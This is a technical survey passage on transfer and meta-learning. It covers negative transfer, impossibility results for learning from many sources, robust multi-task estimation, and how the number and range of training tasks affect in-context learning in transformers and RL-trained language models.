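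An experiment by Eastwood and colleagues shows how a further assumption can help a learner succeed on a new kind of task. The learner sorted coloured digits into two classes. Colour indicated the right class 80% of the time in one source task and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the target task. Shape indicated the right class 75% of the time in all three tasks. Even in the source task where colour was less reliable, it was right more often than shape, so training for the worst source task favoured colour. A learner trained this way reached only 29.0% accuracy on the target task.

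Training for a very high quantile reached 71.4% accuracy, close to the 72.1% of a classifier that never saw colour. At such quantiles, the smoothed estimate penalizes any difference between the losses on the two source tasks, and relying on shape makes these losses equal. The method needed ordinary training first; without it, accuracy was 53.4%. The method worked because the feature that was stable across the source tasks was also stable in the target task, which the source data could not guarantee.

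Spreading training more evenly over the available tasks doesn't replace such knowledge. *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification* (2026) compared uniform sampling of source tasks with sampling that gave each branch of a similarity tree equal weight. Performance depended more on how closely the resulting mix resembled the target tasks than on how diverse it was.

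## When source tasks make the learner worse, and whether it can tell

*Negative transfer* means that source tasks raise a learner's error, and whether they do depends on the baseline. Sloman and colleagues compare the learner with its own earlier state. They call transfer negative when forecasts closer to the source average have larger errors than forecasts further from it. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, compare the learner with one that uses only the target task's examples.

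Whether source tasks help can depend on which of the two baselines is used. Suppose source tasks centre on 1, target tasks centre on 1.8, both have variance 0.05, and the learner's initial guess is 0. Replacing that guess with the source centre lowers the expected squared error from 3.29 to 0.69. But if the learner also has four observations of the target task, with noise variance 1, their average has an expected squared error of 0.25. Pulling this average towards the source centre, with the weight that minimises the expected error on source tasks, raises the error on target tasks to 0.49.

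### How far the centre can move

Let the centre of the target tasks move by $c$ while the variance between tasks stays at $t^2$. The learner doesn't know about the move, so it still puts weight $q=v/(t^2+v)$ on the old centre, where $v=s^2/m$ is the error of the plain average. Its expected squared error becomes

$$(1-q)^2v+q^2(t^2+c^2).$$

This exceeds $v$ when $q(t^2+c^2)>(2-q)v$. Substituting for $q$ gives the threshold for negative transfer:

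$$c^2>t^2+\frac{s^2}{m}.$$

With $t^2=0.05$, $s^2=1$ and $m=4$, the threshold is $c^2=0.30$.

| Variance between source tasks | Weight on the old centre | Shift at which harm begins | Error with no shift | Error after a shift of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.042 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

Learning alone has an error of 0.25 in each of these cases. Tightly clustered source tasks offer the largest gain, but they also make the learner rely heavily on their centre. A smaller shift is therefore enough to do harm, and each further unit of shift adds more error than it would with loosely clustered tasks. With more target data, harm begins at a smaller shift but is less severe. With 100 observations, it begins at $c^2=0.06$, and a shift of 1 gives an error of 0.036, compared with 0.010 for learning alone.

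A learner that knew the size of the shift could avoid the harm by using the weight $v/(t^2+c^2+v)$. For $t^2=0.05$ and $c=1$, this gives an error of 0.20, slightly better than learning alone. But it is hard to detect that the centre has moved. If there is no shift, the average of the target observations has variance $t^2+s^2/m$ around the source centre, which equals the threshold. So a shift at the threshold moves the target average by one standard deviation. With normal distributions, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this shift only 17% of the time. Raising the detection rate to 80% takes about eight target tasks with four observations each.

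Source data can do harm even without a shift. Kim and colleagues study linear regression with more parameters than examples, where the learner picks the smallest weights that fit the data exactly. Their transfer method fits the source first, then moves to the nearest weights that fit the target. Let $\theta$ be the target task's weights, $\Delta$ the difference between source and target weights, $d$ the number of parameters and $m$ the number of source examples, with noise variance $\sigma^2$. For independent, standard normal inputs, their formulas imply that transfer lowers the expected error only if

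$$\|\Delta\|^2<\|\theta\|^2-\frac{\sigma^2d}{d-m-1}.$$

With $\|\theta\|^2=10$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $d=1{,}000$, a source with 499 examples helps as long as $\|\Delta\|^2$ is below 8. A source with 949 examples hurts even when its weights equal the target's, because an exact fit to nearly as many examples as parameters amplifies the noise, which the learner carries over to the target.

### Why the error bound doesn't warn the learner

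Sloman and colleagues simulated negative transfer with Bayesian linear regression. All source tasks had the same two coefficients but different noise levels. The learner started with a prior centred on zero for both coefficients and saw one example from each source task. They measured its error on target tasks with different coefficients, at the input $(1,1)$.

The table follows the steps behind their bound, from the forecast to the source average and then to the target, but uses mean outcomes instead of total variation distances.

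| Source coefficients | Target coefficients | Starting forecast | Source mean | Target mean | Path through the source | Direct distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the first setting, source data move the forecast towards the target, and transfer is positive. In the second, they move it away, and transfer is negative. In the third, the forecast overshoots the target, and transfer is again negative because the starting forecast was more spread out and overlapped more with the target than the final one does. Averaged over 500 simulations for each combination of setting and number of source tasks, the gap between the bound and the actual error was very large only in the two settings with negative transfer, where it was at least as large as the distribution shift. Larger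 gaps were also associated with negative transfer in the Iris test, even after adjusting for the size of the shift.

The bound can also fall as the learner moves away from the target. In the second setting, learning from the source shortens the path from 3 to 2 but increases the distance to the target from 1 to 2. A learner that judged its progress by the bound would wrongly conclude that the source data were helping. Sloman and colleagues recognise that the bound is least useful as a guide for the learners that most need to reduce their error.

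### One biased coin among many

A learner with many sources may be able to compare them and discard the bad ones, depending on how many sources it has and how clearly the good ones stand out. Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, give an example that amounts to a set of coins. All but one are fair, and the learner must work out which side the biased one favours.

Suppose 1,000 coins are each tossed 1,000 times. All are fair except one, which lands on its favoured side 80% of the time. The most lopsided fair coin will probably land on one side about 55% of the time, so the biased coin is easy to find. But if we pool all the tosses and take the majority side, we will pick the wrong side about 27% of the time. Hanneke and Xu propose choosing an answer that no source clearly contradicts. The fair coins don't clearly contradict either side, so this method picks the side that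 the biased coin favours.

Suppose the biased coin lands on its favoured side only 54.8% of the time. Someone who knows which coin is biased will still identify its favoured side correctly 99.9% of the time. But among 100 million fair coins, more than 100,000 will look at least as lopsided in each direction. Hanneke and Xu prove that any method that isn't given this information about which coin is biased then has an error probability of at least 15%.

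### What a ranking of the sources is worth

Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, study this question for classification under a generous assumption: the same classifier $h^*$ is best for every task. Let $\mathcal E_P(h)$ be the excess error of a classifier $h$ on task $P$, compared with $h^*$. A source $P$ has *transfer exponent* $\rho$ to a target $D$ if, for some constant $C$ and every available $h$,

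$$\mathcal E_D(h)\le C\,\mathcal E_P(h)^{1/\rho}.$$

With $\rho=1$, halving the source error halves the upper bound on the target error. With $\rho=2$, an excess error of 0.01 on the source guarantees only that the target's is at most 0.1, ignoring $C$. About $m^{1/\rho}$ target examples are worth as much as $m$ source examples, so 10,000 examples from a source with $\rho=2$ are worth about 100 target examples.

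The exponent $\rho$ can be low even when the total variation distance is large. Suppose the best classifier labels every number above 1/2 as positive. If source inputs are uniform between 0 and 2 and target inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the total variation distance is 1/2, but $\rho=1$ because the source still covers the region around the cut-off. The exponent also depends on which task is the source. It is high if the source rarely produces inputs near the cut-off and the target often does, but it is 1 if the two tasks are swapped.

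The error also depends on label noise. Hanneke and Kpotufe assume that the probability that $h$ and $h^*$ disagree is at most a constant times $\mathcal E_P(h)^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For a single task with $m$ examples, the best excess error is then of order $m^{-1/(2-\beta)}$. This ranges from $1/\sqrt m$ at $\beta=0$, which places no restriction on the noise, to $1/m$ at $\beta=1$, which includes the case where each label is correct with a probability clearly above 1/2.

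Now rank the tasks from the lowest exponent to the highest, with the target included at $\rho=1$. Let $M_k$ be the number of examples in the first $k$ tasks and $\bar\rho_k$ their average exponent, weighted by examples. If all exponents are at least 1, the best possible excess error is, up to logarithms, of order

$$\min_k\;M_k^{-1/((2-\beta)\bar\rho_k)}.$$

For example, suppose $\beta=1/2$ and each source has 100 examples, with 100 sources at $\rho=1$ and 10,000 at $\rho=3$. Ignoring constants, the formula gives 0.002 for the 100 sources with $\rho=1$ alone and 0.045 for all 10,100 sources together.

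A learner that knows only the ranking of the tasks can reach the best rate. For each $k$, it pools the first $k$ tasks and keeps every classifier that does not do significantly worse than the best one on that pool. It then picks a classifier that it kept for every $k$. Such a classifier very probably exists, because $h^*$ is very probably kept every time. The chosen classifier then has the guarantee of the best cut-off $k$. The ranking can be approximate, because misordering tasks on the same side of the best cut-off matters little.

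Without this care, pooling can do serious harm even with one source and a shared best classifier. For $\beta=1/2$, Hanneke and Kpotufe's theorem allows a case with 100 target examples and 23 million source examples in which the pooled fit has an expected excess error of at least 1/4 on the target. The target examples alone would give about 0.05, ignoring constants. With a single source, some method can always adapt without being told how good the source is, but difficulty arises with many sources.

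### Few examples per task

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that no method can replace the ranking when $\beta<1$, the number of source tasks is large enough and each has

$$m<\frac2\beta-1$$

examples. For any learner without the ranking, there is then a case in which its excess error is no better, up to a constant, than the rate for the target examples alone. If it has no target examples, its error stays above a constant. A learner with the ranking can reach any desired accuracy.

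The construction has two inputs. The learner knows the label of the first and must find the usual label of the second. Every example from a good source is the second input with its usual label. Noisy sources rarely produce the second input, and when they do, its label is almost a coin toss.

A good source yields $m$ identical examples. A noisy source occasionally does too, but its label is then wrong almost as often as it is right. Among $K$ noisy sources, the number that do this is of order $K^{1-m\beta/(2-\beta)}$, and the difference between their counts of right and wrong labels fluctuates by the square root of that number. If the exponent is positive, enough noisy sources will produce a fluctuation larger than the number of good sources. For $\beta=1/2$ and $m=2$, the fluctuation is of order $K^{1/6}$, so it takes about 17 million noisy sources to hide 16 good ones, ignoring constants.

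The exponent is positive exactly when $m<2/\beta-1$, so for $\beta=1/2$ the theorem covers at most two examples per task. With more examples per task, the accidents disappear as $K$ grows, and $m$ identical examples reliably identify a good source. Hanneke and Kpotufe left open whether more examples per task would let a learner rank the sources itself.

### Many examples per task

Hanneke and Xu answer that more examples aren't enough, if the number of tasks may grow with them. In their construction, no source is nearly perfect. "Fair" sources produce the second input rarely and with a label only slightly better than a coin toss, and noisy sources are worse on both counts. The target is itself a fair task. A wrong answer costs an excess error of

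$$g=(m\sqrt n)^{-1/(2-\beta)}$$

on the target, where $n$ is the number of source tasks. For $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1 and any $m$, if

$$n\ge m^{m\beta/(1-\beta)},$$

every learner without knowledge of the sources has an expected excess error of at least a constant times $g$. One that knows which sources are fair has a far smaller error. The proof shows that the data look so similar under the two possible answers that no test can reliably separate them.

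For $\beta=1/2$ and ten examples per task, the condition requires ten billion tasks, of which about 4.6 million are fair. If the constant in the noise condition is 2, a majority vote over the fair sources is wrong less than one time in a million, while a vote over all sources is wrong about 8% of the time. With 20 examples per task, the condition requires about $10^{26}$ tasks.

The new result covers any number of examples per task, but a wrong answer adds much less error than in the earlier result, only 0.0001 with ten examples per task. Hanneke and Xu show that pooling is nearly optimal here among learners without extra knowledge, but so is a random guess, because no answer can add more than $g$ to the error. The theorem rules out a method that always matches an informed learner's rate, but it doesn't show that an uninformed learner will have a large error.

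There are several ways around the impossibility results:

- **A ranking.** Someone may know which sources resemble the target most. When tasks drift slowly over time, for example, the most recent ones are usually the closest.
- **Low noise.** If $\beta=1$, pooling everything is nearly optimal, because labels can't be close enough to coin tosses for the noisy sources to drown out the good ones.
- **Enough good data.** If a fixed share of all examples comes from sources with low exponents, the error of pooling depends on those exponents.
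- **Few tasks.** Pooling is also nearly optimal when the number of tasks grows no faster than a power of $\ln m$. What happens between this and exponential growth is an open question.

### Limiting how far other tasks can pull

Assumptions about how tasks resemble each other can also limit the harm from source tasks. The James–Stein estimator, a classical method for estimating several averages, uses the data to set how strongly it pulls the estimates toward their common mean. With known, equal normal noise and at least four tasks, its total expected squared error is lower than that of learning each task alone, whatever the true averages are. As with ordinary shrinkage, a task far from the others can still do much worse than if it were learned alone.

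Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, protect individual tasks by penalizing the absolute distance from a common centre instead of the squared distance. Each task's estimate moves from the task's own average towards the centre by at most $\lambda$, and equals the centre if the average is within $\lambda$ of it. The centre is a Huber estimate, which behaves like a mean for tasks close together and limits the influence of outliers.

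In the Gaussian example with four observations, suppose $\lambda=1$ and the centre is known. The expected squared error is then at most $0.25+1=1.25$, however far the target lies from the centre. Ordinary shrinkage with $t^2=0.05$ has an expected squared error of 6.3 when the target is 3 away from the centre, and this error grows without limit as the distance increases.

Duan and Wang assume that all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ tasks lie within a distance $w$ of some centre. The rest can be anywhere. With noise variance 1 and $m$ observations per task, the average squared error is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

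$$\frac1{mn}+\min\Big(w^2,\frac1m\Big)+\frac\varepsilon m.$$

The learner doesn't need to know $w$ or $\varepsilon$, and a lower bound shows that knowing both would improve the rate by at most a logarithmic factor. For 1,000 tasks with 100 observations each, $w=0.02$ and 5% outliers, the expression is 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for learning each task alone. Most of the last term would remain even if the learner knew which tasks were outliers, because it would still have to estimate those tasks from their own data.

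The theorem limits how much worse the method can do than learning each task alone, but the limit includes a large constant. With 100 tasks, four observations each and 95% confidence, the theorem's $\lambda$ is 11.7, or 23 standard errors of a task's average. The estimate for a task ten units from the centre would then be pulled all the way to the centre. With so few observations, real protection requires a smaller $\lambda$, which the user has to tune.

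Duan and Wang's result doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because it uses a different informed learner for comparison. Duan and Wang's informed learner is told how many tasks are outliers and how close the other tasks are, while Hanneke and Kpotufe's is told which sources are good. Duan and Wang's method also gains little when most tasks are outliers, and bad sources are the overwhelming majority in both impossibility constructions.

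Later work still assumes that an unknown minority of tasks are outliers but changes what the other tasks share. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) allows their feature subspaces to be similar rather than identical, and its method is designed to match single-task learning when the similarity is low. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) replaces Duan and Wang's penalty to handle regression tasks whose inputs barely vary in some directions.

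A robust learner can limit the harm from bad sources even when it cannot estimate how much the good ones helped. Duan and Wang point out that the data determine $w$ only to within about $1/\sqrt m$, even when there are no outliers. An estimate of the error bound can so be off by about $1/m$, which is as large as the entire error of learning a task alone.

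## Transformers trained on many tasks: experiments on task number and range

Most learners in the theorems so far follow a designed rule, such as shrinkage towards a centre or a few gradient steps from learned starting weights. A transformer can instead learn such a rule through training. It receives a sequence of examples from one task and then predicts the outcome for a new input. The next sequence may come from another task, so the network has to infer the task from the examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to a new task by processing a few examples of it. This ability, called *in-context learning*, is a form of meta-learning in which the source tasks determine the weights and the examples in the input are the target task's data.

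Large language models learn in context from text, but nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large body of text. Much of the research therefore uses simulated regression tasks, where one can set the number and range of tasks exactly and calculate the best possible predictions.

### Two reference predictors

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on linear regression with eight inputs. Each task is a vector $w$ of eight weights, and the outcomes are $y=\langle w,x\rangle$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2=0.25$. Before training, they drew $M$ weight vectors from a standard normal distribution. Each training sequence used one of these vectors, with up to 16 examples and fresh inputs and noise. The test tasks were new vectors from the same distribution.

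They compared the network with two predictors. One, here the *list predictor*, knows the $M$ source vectors and assumes that every task is one of them. After the examples $(x_j,y_j)$, it predicts with the weighted average

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^M p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\Big(-\frac1{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-\langle w_i,x_j\rangle\big)^2\Big),$$

so vectors that fit the examples better count for more. The other is ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$. It knows the full task distribution but not the list, and shrinks its estimate towards zero, the centre of that distribution. The list predictor has the lowest possible expected loss on the source tasks, and ridge regression has the lowest on new ones.

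For example, suppose there is one input and the list contains only the weights −1 and 1. The new task has weight 0.5, and 16 examples with $x=1$ have outcomes that average 0.5. Ridge regression estimates the weight as 0.49, but the list predictor puts almost all its weight on 1. More examples of this kind would move ridge regression closer to 0.5 and the list predictor closer to 1. A network that minimized its training loss perfectly would make the same mistake as the list predictor.

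### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues use "task diversity" for the number of different source tasks $M$, not for how evenly the tasks cover the shared directions. With up to about 64 source tasks, the network did very well on the source tasks and badly on new ones, like the list predictor. With more source tasks, it did better than the list predictor on new tasks, and its error approached that of ridge regression.

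To locate the change more precisely, they kept $M$ fixed and trained on more sequences per task. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, this made the network more like the list predictor. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though the list predictor would have had a lower training loss. The standard training run had 128 million sequences, so with 32,768 tasks the network saw each task about 3,900 times.

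A further test used tasks midway between two source tasks. With 32 source tasks, the network did no better than the list predictor. With 1,024 it did better than the list predictor but worse than ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also replaced each vector on the list with a small cloud of vectors, using the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than the resulting predictor, so a blurred memory of the list doesn't explain its performance.

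The threshold rose from roughly $2^{14}$ tasks with 8 inputs to $2^{15}$ with 16 and $2^{16}$ with 32. The number of tasks needed to cover all possible weight vectors grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the network can't be relying on having seen a similar task. For a smaller transformer, the threshold lay between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised it. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

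### A threshold that theory can locate

*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) calculates the error for a much simpler network. The network keeps the part of a transformer that compares the elements of its input with each other, but omits the usual normalization and further layers. In the calculation, the numbers of inputs ($d$), source tasks ($k$), training sequences ($n$) and examples per sequence ($\ell$) all grow, with $k$ and $\ell$ proportional to $d$, and $n$ proportional to $d^2$, the approximate number of adjustable parameters. Parts of the derivation are heuristic, but simulations agree with the results.

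Their measure is the error on new tasks minus the error on source tasks. For very long sequences and very many of them, this gap is

$$\Big(1-\frac kd\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\Big)\quad\text{if }k<d,\qquad 0\quad\text{if }k>d,$$

where $\rho$ is the noise variance, $c=n/(d\ell)$, and the part of the outcome that depends on the inputs has variance 1. Without noise, the gap is just $1-k/d$. This has a simple geometric meaning: $k$ source vectors span only $k$ of the $d$ directions, and a random new vector has on average a share $1-k/d$ of its squared length outside them. With 100 inputs and 50 source tasks, the network misses half of a typical new task.

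With shorter sequences, the gap remains at $k=d$ but eventually shrinks in proportion to $d/k$. The list predictor needs a number of tasks exponential in $d$ to reach the same accuracy on new tasks. Lu and colleagues also trained small transformers with the usual nonlinear layers on 20, 40 and 80 inputs. The gap closed when the number of tasks was somewhat below the number of inputs.

For eight inputs, this theory puts the threshold at eight tasks, while Raventós and colleagues found one above 16,000. The theoretical threshold is the number of tasks at which new tasks stop being harder than source tasks. The experimental threshold is the number at which extra training on the same tasks stops bringing the network closer to the list predictor, and performance on new tasks had already improved well below that number. The networks also differ in how much they can memorize. With eight inputs,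 the simplified network has 72 adjustable numbers, enough to store nine weight vectors. The standard transformer of Raventós and colleagues has about 1.6 million weights, many more than it would take to store 16,384 vectors of eight numbers.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two such thresholds. The first arises because memorization takes longer when there are more tasks, while the part of the network that generalizes forms in about the same time regardless. The second is probably a capacity limit, beyond which the network can't store and retrieve all the tasks even with unlimited time.

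Because memorization is slower, the length of training also matters. When the smaller transformer of Raventós and colleagues had too few source tasks, it first moved towards ridge regression and later away from it. The time of this turning point grew in proportion to about $M^{0.47}$, so 16 times as many tasks delayed it by a factor of nearly four. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) derives the same order of events for a model of documents generated from a mixture of topics. Above a threshold number of topics, the general solution appears first and a specialized one later replaces it. The general solution lasts longer when there are more topics. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the test loss rises during training when there are few tasks and falls steadily when there are many. A network with too few source tasks can therefore do better on new tasks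 if training stops early.

More tasks can also help beyond linear regression. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) uses outcomes that are a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the inputs. With 24 inputs and a fixed total of 1.2 million training sequences, raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192 narrowed the gap in error between source and new tasks. For a learner that adapts its features, the gap narrowed mainly because error on new tasks fell. A learner with fixed features also became less accurate on the source tasks.

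### A wider range of tasks

Drawing more tasks from a distribution doesn't widen its range. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied the range by drawing source tasks from a cap of the sphere of weight vectors of length 1. The cap contains all vectors within a chosen angle of a fixed centre, so at 180 degrees it is the whole sphere. Each sequence had 50 examples, with ten inputs each, and a new task, so the number of tasks was not the limiting factor.

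Networks trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees had low error inside the cap and higher error outside it. With larger caps, the error was low and about the same everywhere on the sphere, including the part left out of training. The change came at about 135 degrees when the outcomes were noisy, at 135 degrees in a classification problem, and at 60 or 135 degrees for small nonlinear functions, depending on how their parameters were drawn.

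In ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap contains 94% of the sphere, so the network had only a small region left to extrapolate to. In three dimensions, the same cap contains 75%, but the change still came near 120 degrees. The angle therefore seems to matter more than the share of tasks covered. The change came at the same angle in networks with two, three and ten layers.

The density ratio between target and source tasks is infinite outside the cap, so bounds that rely on it are vacuous there. A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap gives tasks outside it zero weight. The network can do better there because the same method, ordinary least squares, solves every linear task. Networks trained on wide caps performed much like least squares. Networks trained on narrow caps had lower error than least squares inside the cap when given few examples, just as shrinkage saves the most data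 when tasks lie close together.

Goddard and colleagues then varied the angle and the number of tasks together, in 480 networks with between 4 and 2,048 source tasks. There were three outcomes:

- With too few tasks for the size of the cap, the network failed on new tasks even inside it.
- With enough tasks from a narrow cap, it handled new tasks inside the cap but not outside.
- With enough tasks from a wide cap, it handled new tasks everywhere.

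Training on more tasks can't fully make up for a narrow range of tasks. When there are few tasks, a wider range can even raise the error inside the cap, because the tasks lie further apart.

The most distant test tasks in these experiments are more like the training tasks than their distance suggests, because the vector opposite the centre of the cap is the central vector with its sign reversed and so lies along a direction that training covered well. Goddard and colleagues cite another experiment in which transformers failed when the test vectors were perpendicular to all the source vectors. They also cite failures when the distribution of inputs changed or when the outcomes followed a different kind of function. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, also found that transformers performed poorly on unfamiliar kinds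 of function. The networks behaved as if they were fitting a kind of function from training to the new examples.

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a partial theory of such results. It defines diversity through low-dimensional subspaces and proves that diverse source tasks can enable generalization to regions where the training distribution has zero density. Experiments with the language model architecture GPT-2 were consistent with the theory.

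### Target tasks with a different spread

Source and target tasks can also cover the same directions in different proportions. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory of Lu and colleagues to this case. The task vectors have mean zero, with one covariance matrix for the source tasks and another for the target tasks. The error is the sum of two terms. One depends on the target tasks only through their total variance. The other measures misalignment and is large when the target tasks vary mostly in directions where the source tasks varied little.

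With unlimited source tasks and training sequences, the network applies the standard shrinkage weight, $s/(a+s)$, to each direction separately. Here $a$ is the variance of the source tasks in that direction and $s$ is the noise variance of the estimate from the examples. In each direction, shrinkage adds the square of this weight times the target variance to the error.

Suppose the sequences have twice as many examples as there are inputs, the outcome noise is 0.01, and the variances of the source tasks run evenly from almost 0 to 2. This gives $s=0.505$ and the following errors for target tasks with the same total variance.

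| Target tasks | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| All variance in the source tasks' strongest direction | 0.25 |
| Same distribution as the source tasks | 0.31 |
| All variance in the source tasks' weakest direction | 1.15 |

A predictor that always answers zero has an error of 1.01 in each case. The trained network does worse on the weakest direction, because it removes almost all of the useful signal there and still adds noise from the other directions. A network trained on very few tasks would use hardly any directions and have an error close to 1.01, so more source tasks make the error worse in this case. Letey and colleagues also found, in their formula and in simulations, that adding source tasks lowered the error for well-aligned target tasks but could raise it for poorly aligned ones.

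Their measure of misalignment also predicted which target distributions were hard for a two-layer transformer with 20 inputs. The measure's rank correlation with the transformer's error was 0.99. The correlation was 0.96 for a simpler measure that does not account for the limited number of tasks and examples, and only 0.39 for a general-purpose measure of similarity.

Letey and colleagues also show that the target distribution isn't always the best one to train on. In an example with 100 inputs and few source tasks, training on tasks that varied mostly in the strongest directions worked better, because the network learned those directions well instead of learning all directions poorly. Concentrating the tasks too much in those directions raised the error again, and the advantage shrank as the number of source tasks grew.

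### Supplying the prior at run time

A network trained on a single task distribution stores it in its weights, so replacing it requires more training. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) instead train a network on many task distributions. Each input contains 20 data sets from different tasks, followed by examples of the target task, and all the tasks in an input come from the same distribution. In the coin example, the network would see several tosses of each of 20 coins before the first toss of a new one, so it could infer which world the coins came from.

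In their first experiment, each task had eight weights with variance 1 around a common mean, and the mean varied between −8 and 8 from one input to the next. The network's predictions closely matched those of a Bayesian method that was given the form of the model and the same data. A network without the 20 data sets did worse, especially with few examples of the target task. Zhu and colleagues also checked that the network used the extra data sets as information about the task distribution, rather than pooling them with the target task's examples.

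The network still worked for some means outside the training range. With few target examples, it beat the Bayesian method, which assumed that the mean lay between −8 and 8. The network did less well on distributions that produce many extreme tasks. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Student's $t$-distributions, whose tails become heavier as a parameter $\nu$ falls. A network trained at $\log\nu=3$ did well in tests down to $\log\nu=1$, but not at $\log\nu\le0$, where the distribution has no mean. To do well there, it needed heavier-tailed distributions in training too.

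A test on temperature records shows how extra data sets can worsen a network's predictions. The network predicted temperatures from place, time and elevation, with and without two extra data sets from the same region but other periods. Lower log loss means better predictions.

| Training and test data | Log loss without extra data sets | Log loss with two |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples from all of 2019 | −2.02 | −2.33 |
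| Trained on 2019, tested on 2020 | −2.00 | −2.31 |
| Trained on January to June 2019, tested on July to December | −0.39 | 7.13 |

In the last row, the network had never trained on the second half of a year. The extra data sets improved the validation loss on late-June data from −1.28 to −2.06, so the failure was not visible in validation. A variant that ignores the order of the extra data sets failed much less badly, with a loss of −0.20. Supplying a prior at run time therefore doesn't remove the dependence on training, because the network has to learn how to use the prior, and what it learns may apply only to the distributions it trained on.

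### Number and variety of tasks for language models

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning in many "environments", programs that set problems and check the answers. Such an environment is closer to one of Baxter's tasks than to his task distribution. According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), "environment scaling" can mean more attempts at a fixed benchmark, more tasks under the same rules, or new environments with different rules. These changes can affect performance on new tasks very differently.

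*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) has the cleanest test of how the number of training environments affects accuracy. The team built 400 environments, such as sorting, Sudoku and integration, and set aside 50 at random for testing. They then trained four language models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the others, using the same training set-up. Every model's accuracy on the 50 unseen environments rose with the number of training environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so more data from one environment did not substitute for more environments. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' results below their threshold. Since the test environments are a random sample from the same collection, the experiment mainly tests the effect of adding tasks from one distribution.

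Zeng and colleagues also tested transfer to six standard benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. Training one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on all 400 environments raised its average score by 3.4 percentage points, while continuing its original training raised the score by 0.5 points with more than three times the computation. Because the new environments also adjusted their difficulty to the model, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their number.

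Adding training environments usually helps less as their number grows. In *Agent-World*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to use software tools in up to 1,978 environments. The average score on four tests rose from 18.4% without these environments to 38.5% with all of them, and most of the gain came from the first 500. Half of the total gain came from a single web search test, on which the score rose from 7% to 47%. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports a larger gain from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) concludes that gains grow with the logarithm of the number of environments but level off quickly if the environments are too similar.

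Other studies compare variety with quantity of data. In *DIVE* (2026), a wider range of tools and tool combinations improved results on unfamiliar tasks more than additional data did, even with a quarter of the data. *Forge* (2026) found a much smaller effect for optimization problems. Training on ten kinds of problem gave a score of 53.6 on unfamiliar tests, while training on three kinds, with 3.3 times as much data per kind, gave 53.0. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared 20,000 artificial problems from four environments with 25,000 real programming problems. The artificial problems gave better results on mathematics, but the two sets differ in content as well as variety.

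These results agree with the small-scale experiments that new tasks benefit from more and more varied source tasks, and that extra data from a few tasks is a poor substitute. However, the gains are mostly gradual, with no comparable threshold, and there is no equivalent of ridge regression to show how close a language model is to the best possible performance. Language models have also learned from a huge amount of text before this training begins, whereas the small transformers start with random weights, so a language model trained on "one environment" has not seen only one task.

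The closest parallel to a threshold comes from experiments on robots. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), further training on a single task made a robot's control model worse at handling unfamiliar objects. As the number of training tasks grew, further training began to improve how the model handled these objects, but only for training methods with a *critic*, a component that estimates how well an action will turn out.
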